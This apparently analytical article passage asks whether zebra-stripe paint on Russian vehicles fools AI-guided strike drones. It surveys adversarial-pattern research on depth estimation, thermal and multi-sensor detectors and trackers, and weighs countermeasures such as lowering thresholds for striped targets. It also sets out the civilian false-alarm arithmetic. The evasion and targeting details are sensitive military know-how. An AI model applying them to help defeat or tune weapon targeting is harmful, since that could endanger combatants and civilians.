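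The team also developed two defences and tested them in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors. For conventional programs, it added a step that recognises repeating patterns and stops the program from choosing a false match. For AI systems, it changed the models so that they respond differently to such patterns, which Rampazzi contrasts with training a model on more examples of them. If the second defence works as described, painters could not defeat it just by switching to a new repeating design, which might work against a detector retrained on particular paint schemes.

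The projected pattern was also an easier test than paint would be. A projector can put a regular, sharp-edged grid on a flat surface, while a brush leaves uneven stripes and a canvas cover bends them.

### Patterns computed to disturb depth

*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures that had worked well in digital tests performed poorly as printed patches. Leaving regular gaps between the repeats, which formed stripes, made the patches much more effective. These patches misled two leading depth networks and a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. A program computed both the stripes and the texture inside them, so the result is little evidence of how stripes painted by eye would perform.

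The test in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) more closely matches the view from a moving vehicle. A small ground robot carried two cameras, 30 centimetres apart and at about the height of a car's roof. In each test, it took about 144 pairs of pictures as it drove towards printed patches, stopping 2 metres away. That distance suits research on self-driving cars but is far shorter than the range at which a strike drone picks a target.

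*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) computes a texture for the vehicle's whole surface, rather than a patch that covers only part of it. The texture makes the vehicle blend into the background in the depth map, an image in which each pixel's value is a distance. When the researchers connected the depth software to a full driving system, the system missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. They tested the texture in simulation and with real pairs of cameras.

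A network that estimates depth from a single camera learns to judge distance from cues such as size, perspective and where an object meets the ground, because it has no second image to compare. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, computed textures to mislead such networks. Earlier flat patches had changed the estimated depth only in a small area and failed from many angles, so the researchers designed a texture to suit different types of vehicle and keep working in rain and fog. Stripes chosen by eye could disturb such a network only by hiding or imitating the cues it has learned, and they do not change where a truck's wheels touch the road.

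Some detectors draw a three-dimensional box with a position, length, width, height and heading. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers engraved computed scratches on a transparent cover in front of the camera. The scratches shifted the distances that a 3D detector and a single-camera depth network estimated for a real vehicle. Small optical disturbances can therefore move a 3D box, but people painting a vehicle have no access to the drone's lens.

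There is less evidence on heading. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used repeated background textures to disrupt software that calculates a camera's position and direction, which is a different task from estimating which way a truck is facing. A network that estimates a truck's heading would probably rely on features such as the windscreen and wheel positions, and stripes across the cab might make it confuse the front with the back. People made that mistake with ships in about 3% of the trials by Lovell and colleagues, and the rate did not differ between patterns.

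### Which of these estimates a strike drone needs

A guided drone needs less information about its target than a First World War torpedo did, because it can correct its course many times a second. The torpedo couldn't correct its aim after launch, so misjudging the ship's heading caused a wider miss the further the torpedo ran. A drone will hit a truck that is driving steadily if it keeps the direction to the truck constant as it closes in. For this, its software needs only the truck's position in the picture and the drone's own motion, not the truck's distance, length or heading.

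Newdick lists recognition, identification, classification and tracking among the tasks of machine vision in AI-guided drones, but does not mention distance or heading. This fits Defense Express's objection to the comparison with naval dazzle. However, the makers publish little about their drones, and some may well calculate distance, for example to decide when to start the dive or to reject objects too small to be trucks.

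Those that do probably don't rely on two matched cameras. The Hornet's two cameras reportedly face in different directions, so they can't serve as a stereo pair. With two forward cameras 30 centimetres apart and the focal length used above, a target 400 metres away would shift by only 0.75 pixels between the two images. Even with one camera at each tip of the Hornet's two-metre wing, the shift would be only 5 pixels, and an error of half a pixel would change the distance estimate by about 10%. The Florida result is therefore more relevant to drones that use stereo cameras to avoid nearby obstacles. Such a drone might swerve away from a striped truck, unless its software ignores obstacle warnings during an attack.

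A drone can also estimate its distance from a truck using its own height and the truck's angle below the horizon, regardless of what the truck looks like. If it flies 200 metres above flat ground and sees the truck 30° below the horizon, the distance is 200 / sin 30° = 400 metres. The software could then use that distance to check whether a box is the right size for a truck. It could also work out a moving truck's heading from how its position on the road changes over a second or two, which would be less sensitive to paint than a judgement from a single picture.

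## Infrared, tracking, human checks and other ways to recognise a painted vehicle

A drone that fails to recognise a striped truck in one colour picture may still find it by measuring heat, looking again a second later, or passing the video to a larger network or a person. Some of these methods need equipment that the Hornet reportedly lacks, and bold paint can interfere with several of them.

### What stripes look like in heat

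An ordinary camera records the sunlight that a surface reflects. A thermal camera records infrared radiation that the surface itself gives off, and produces a single brightness value for each pixel. *AdvDyn* (2026), a paper on deceiving thermal cameras, explains that this brightness depends on temperature and on emissivity, which measures how readily a material radiates heat. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, use the standard law:

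j = ε · σ · T⁴

Here j is the power that each square metre radiates, ε is the emissivity (between 0 and 1), σ is a constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. Ordinary paints have an emissivity of about 0.9 whatever their colour. A white stripe and the green next to it therefore look almost the same to a thermal camera if they are equally warm, while a running engine and its exhaust stand out.

Sunlight complicates this, because dark paint absorbs more of it. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, estimate the temperature of a sunlit surface as

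T_surface = ( αG / (εσ) + T_air⁴ )^(1/4)

where α is the share of sunlight that the surface absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white, and G is the sun's power per square metre. With G at 800 watts, an emissivity of 0.9 and air at 20 °C, the formula gives about 110 °C for black and 47 °C for white. The gap is far too large, because the formula leaves out the wind and the heat that passes into the material underneath.

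Measured differences are smaller. In *Experimental evidence that stripes do not cool zebras* (2018), Horváth, Pereszlényi and colleagues covered water-filled barrels with hides and photographed them with a thermal camera. In the middle of sunny days, the black stripes on an artificial striped hide were 6 to 12 °C warmer than the white ones. On living zebras in the shade, the difference was less than 0.2 °C, and earlier studies had found that black stripes were cooler than white ones at night. Colours with less contrast also differ less in temperature. In *Sunlit zebra stripes may confuse the thermal perception of blood vessels*, black stripes on a grey barrel were 1.5 to 2 °C warmer than the grey in sunlight.

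Colour affects the temperature of real bodywork too. Berkeley Lab's *Cool Colors for Cars Could Improve Fuel Economy, Reduce Emissions* (2011) describes two nearly identical cars parked in the Californian sun. The silver car's roof was up to 25 °C cooler than the black car's. But each car was a single colour, and airflow over a moving truck would reduce the temperature difference between stripes. Heat also spreads sideways through steel, but by a rough calculation only about 5 centimetres in a panel a millimetre thick, so it would blur the edges of a 30-centimetre stripe without removing it.

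A zebra-striped truck may therefore look striped to a thermal camera on a sunny afternoon, but much like any other truck in the shade. A 10 °C difference between stripes changes the radiated power by about 14%, enough to show up clearly. A thermal detector trained only on plain trucks could have trouble recognising the striped one, just as a visible-light detector might.

Newdick expects that infrared sensors may have no trouble with the paint, "especially at longer wavelengths". Wavelength matters because near-infrared cameras, which detect light just beyond visible red, still record reflected sunlight. White and dark paint can therefore contrast strongly in their images, although Berkeley Lab notes that some dark paints reflect near-infrared light well.

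Some research on "thermal" detection is not relevant here because it uses simulated thermal images. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) made theirs by converting ordinary drone photographs to greyscale and recolouring them. In these images a white stripe looks like the hottest part of a truck, although in real sunlight it would be among the coolest.

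For the Hornet, the question may not arise yet. By Shumlianskyi's account, both of its cameras are daylight cameras.

### Detectors that combine sensors

Several cameras are harder to fool at once if each measures something different. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, put three kinds of camera on a drone. The first was thermal. The second measured polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which can reveal the edges of manufactured surfaces against vegetation. The third recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light. Each camera had its own small detector, and the software accepted a vehicle if at least two detectors put a box in the same place, or if one gave a score above 0.75.

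The thermal detector alone had an mAP of 73.1, and the best single detector, which used polarisation, had 77.2. The combination reached 82.7. The combination also found 70% of the vehicles, compared with 52% for the thermal detector. The vehicles were small in the frame, as in a drone's search (a typical tank covered about 34 by 34 pixels). But they were scale models, with camouflage meant to blend in rather than stand out.

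Bold stripes might be a harder test for this voting rule. The polarisation and multispectral cameras both depend on reflected light, so the same paint could disturb both their detectors. The thermal detector would then have to score above 0.75 on its own, although a much lower score would be enough if another detector agreed. The thermal detector also missed a metal tank in one scene, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the low emissivity of metal. Ordinary paint would normally remove that problem.

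Several teams have tried to fool visible and infrared detectors at once. Their most relevant results for the trucks come from the control patterns, which were not optimised to fool a detector. Long and colleagues tested foam boards 1.2 metres square on car roofs. Single-colour boards hid at most 5.5% of vehicles in visible light and 10.9% in infrared, compared with 71.5% and 75.6% for a computed pattern. The paper presents these as real-world results, but the 71.5% also appears among its digital scores, so it may not come from printed boards. The printed patterns reportedly worked in outdoor flights at up to 90 or 100 metres, but the paper gives no success rates for them.

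The computed patterns worked in infrared largely because their designers had accounted for heat. When Long and colleagues left out the step that predicts how each colour will look to a thermal camera, the success rate in infrared fell from 73.8% to 20.7%. Huang and colleagues designed patches made of materials with different emissivities, such as aluminium and ceramics, and tested them only in simulation. When they ignored the materials' real properties, the success rate in infrared fell from 76.8% to 17.4%. Nothing suggests that the Russian painters considered heat.

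Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, tested a detector called COMO, which merges the visible and infrared pictures inside the network. On drone images, random patches hid 3.3% of vehicles, Long and colleagues' method hid 54.5%, and the new method hid 64.2%. However, the new method also edits the infrared picture to stop the network matching it to the visible one. The edit shifts the vehicle slightly out of position, which paint cannot do. Before they added the shift, their patch hid between 44% and 53%.

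These controls suggest that a bold but unplanned pattern does little against combined sensors. However, they may understate the effect of the Russian paint, because its stripes cover nearly all of a vehicle rather than only part of it, as a patch does.

### Ten looks at the same truck

The earlier example of 20 video frames showed how a small chance of detection adds up. How much this helps a drone depends on how many detections its software requires before it reacts. If the detector finds a truck with probability p in each look, and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one detection in ten is

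1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

| Chance in each look | At least one detection in ten | At least three in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% |

Suppose paint lowers the chance of detecting a truck from 70% to 30% per look, and a drone takes ten independent looks at each truck. If the drone reacts to any single detection, it still finds 97% of the trucks, so the paint makes little difference. It finds only 62% if it waits for three detections to avoid false alarms from objects such as bushes.

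In practice, successive looks are not independent, because the paint, light and background stay the same from one frame to the next. If its camera records 30 frames a second, the Hornet covers about a metre between frames at cruising speed. Over ten frames, it closes from 400 metres to about 390, and the truck in the earlier example grows from 20 pixels to 20.5, so the detector receives almost the same picture each time.

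In the extreme case, the 30% could mean that the detector finds the truck in every frame on three approaches out of ten, and in no frame on the other seven. Ten looks during an approach are then no more likely to find the truck than one. In a milder case, the detector has a 50% chance per look on half of the approaches, perhaps those with the sun behind the drone, and a 10% chance on the other half. The average is still 30%, but the chance of at least one detection in ten looks falls from 97% to about 83%. The trials with printed patterns mostly report average scores or results from separate photographs, which don't show whether misses come in long runs.

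Looks a second apart help the drone more. Over ten of them, a drone flying towards the truck would go from 400 metres away to about 120, where the truck is 66 pixels long, and the paint would have to work at every distance in between. A drone that only passes the truck at a distance gets fewer chances to recognise it.

### When a tracker follows the wrong thing

Even a tracker that uses a neural network may not need to recognise that its target is a truck. One common type compares each new frame with a stored picture of the target. If the operator locks on to a striped truck, that picture includes the stripes.

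Trackers have a different weakness. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested camera drones that follow a person, who opened an umbrella printed with a computed pattern. The tracker's confidence score stayed high, but its box shrank to a small part of the umbrella. These drones estimate distance from the size of the box, so the smaller box made them fly closer. The researchers also produced the effect on three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect.

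A tracker's high confidence therefore doesn't prove that it is following the right thing. Such an error would do little to protect a truck, because a strike drone is trying to get closer anyway, and a tracking box on any part of the truck leads it there. To protect the truck, a pattern would have to make the tracker switch to something else. The umbrella patterns also worked best within about 20 metres. On a strict measure of success in recorded video, the main version averaged about 54% against the trackers it was designed for, but only 4% against others. The trackers mostly kept working with an ordinary umbrella, so ordinary stripes seem unlikely to make them fail.

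Engineers can check a tracker by comparing its box with the output of a separate detector. Xie and colleagues tested one such check, which also compares the person's estimated pose over time. It raised an alarm in 3.7% of normal cases and 88.8% of cases with the computed pattern, but also in 66.3% of cases with an ordinary umbrella. A version of the pattern designed to evade the check set it off in 52.4% of cases, less often than the ordinary umbrella.

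This false-alarm problem could make paint more useful, because a strike drone that dropped its target whenever its detector and tracker disagreed might abandon a striped truck it was following correctly.

### Software that looks for suspicious patterns

Some defences search for the pattern itself. A program may look for a region with an unusual amount of fine detail or too much influence on the detector's output, then cover it with grey and run the detector again. Other programs slide a blank square across the picture and check whether the output changes.

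These methods work only if enough of the object remains visible once the program has covered the pattern. That is plausible for the patches used by Long and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, which cover no more than 30% of the vehicle or of its box. On a truck 80 pixels long and 25 high, a mask of 20 by 20 pixels hides a fifth of the truck, leaving plenty to recognise. When paint covers the whole truck, a mask that covers the whole pattern also hides the truck, and a smaller mask leaves most of the stripes visible.

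But the program may not need to remove the paint. If it marks a truck-sized patch of suspicious pattern on a road, that patch is already worth a second look. In the earlier tests on overhead images, most computed patches were easier to detect than the vehicles under them, which supports this idea.

Other defences clean up the entire picture or the network's internal values. Zhu and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack, which succeeded 78.4% of the time without any. Filtering the input pictures lowered this to 74.5%, and smoothing the values inside the network lowered it to 73.3%. Adversarial training, which retrains the network on attacked pictures, lowered it the most, to 52.1%. Filters might do better against a pattern alone, because this attack also depends partly on shifting the infrared image, which a filter can't reverse. Even so, a filter meant to remove faint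 computed disturbances is unlikely to remove a 30-centimetre-wide white stripe on one of the trucks.

### Larger networks that use language

An open-vocabulary detector searches a picture for objects that match a written description, instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It is trained on large collections of captioned pictures, in which trucks come in many colours, so striped trucks should differ less from its training examples than from those of a network trained on green army trucks. An operator could also prompt it with "a truck with zebra stripes" without retraining it.

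The evidence only partly supports this. In Lou and colleagues' simulation, GLIP, a detector of this kind, was less affected by the computed pattern than most of the smaller detectors, but its score still fell by over a quarter. Chatbots recognised the striped KamAZ, while the vision-language models in Fang and colleagues' tests did badly on computed patterns. Larger networks may well cope with ordinary paint but still be vulnerable to computed patterns.

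They also have to run on the drone's computer. Wang and colleagues ran their three small detectors on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful computer for robots and drones, in 16 milliseconds per set of pictures. Each detector has roughly 7 million weights. A vision-language model such as Qwen3.5-9B has about 9 billion, which take up 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each. It might run on an Orin, but it would probably run slowly, if at all, on the $100 boards that some Russian drones reportedly carry. Storing the weights in so few bits may also make the model less sensitive to shape and texture, as Kim and colleagues found with smaller networks.

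As a compromise, a small detector with a low threshold could pick out possible trucks, and the large model could examine only those parts of the picture. The Hornet takes about 13 seconds to cover 400 metres, so a model that needed two seconds per object could check six in that time. A computer on the ground could do the same work faster, as long as jamming didn't cut the link.

### What an operator can recover

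People can easily see the stripes, but human review protects against missed targets only if the operator sees the trucks that the software has missed. Brave1 says Ukraine requires a human to authorise every strike, a rule that guards mainly against hitting the wrong target.

Paint could become more useful as each operator takes on more drones, even if the software stays the same, because the operator may notice fewer of the vehicles the software misses. As an invented example, suppose the software marks 60 of 100 striped trucks. An operator watching video from one drone might notice half of the other 40, bringing the total to 80. The same operator watching four drones might notice only one in eight, bringing the total to 65.

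It is hard to design a pattern that deceives both software and people. Zhu and colleagues criticised earlier computed patterns because people notice them at once, and tried to make their own look like rust, dried mud or other natural surfaces. On its own, this change reduced the pattern's success from 53.1% to 44.2%, because it gave the program less choice of colours and shapes. The Russian painters have avoided this compromise by not trying to hide vehicles from people.

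### Using the stripes to find the truck

Newdick suggests that drones could search for the stripes, in which case the paint would help them find the vehicle. The software could accept a lower score for "truck" when it also finds stripes, so it wouldn't have to strike everything striped. For example, with a threshold of 0.35 for striped objects and 0.5 for everything else, it would report the striped truck that scored 0.41 earlier.

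Marijan warned that the software may react to other things with similar markings. On a hypothetical road with 100 military trucks, 20 of them striped, and 900 civilian vehicles, the software might find 18 of the striped trucks by their paint. It might also raise false alarms over some civilian vehicles, perhaps because of hazard markings, advertising or the shadows of roadside trees.

| Civilian vehicles mistaken for striped trucks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
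|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1 | 95% |
| 1% | 9 | 67% |
| 5% | 45 | 29% |

Treating every striped vehicle as hostile is safe only if no other vehicles have stripes. Even with an error rate of 1%, one in three alarms is for a civilian vehicle, because civilian vehicles far outnumber hostile ones. The error rate would rise if civilian drivers copied the paint in the hope that it would protect them.

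Decoys would also weaken the cue. If Russian soldiers painted stripes on 50 wrecks or dummies, and the software flagged 45 of them along with 9 civilian vehicles, only 18 of its 72 alarms, or a quarter, would be real. A strike on a dummy wastes a drone that reportedly costs $6,000, while a strike on a striped delivery van kills the driver. A crew might therefore accept many false alarms from decoys but should accept very few from civilian vehicles, and it can't set separate limits unless the software can distinguish the two.

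Other sensors might help identify the decoys. Wang and colleagues trained their system to treat metal and plastic vehicles as separate classes, since plastic ones are likely to be dummies, though they tested it only on models. A thermal camera could detect a warm engine. Neither method is conclusive, because a burned-out truck is made of metal and a real truck parked all night is cold. These methods also wouldn't protect a civilian van, which is both metal and warm. To avoid mistaking the van for a target, the drone needs either software that reliably recognises civilian vehicles under unusual paint or an operator with enough time and a clear enough picture to identify it.

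Distance also limits the cue. With the camera in the earlier examples, 20-centimetre stripes blend together beyond about 200 metres, so the software could use them only late in the search. Within that range, repainting the vehicle plain green would not prevent recognition if the detector had kept its original training.
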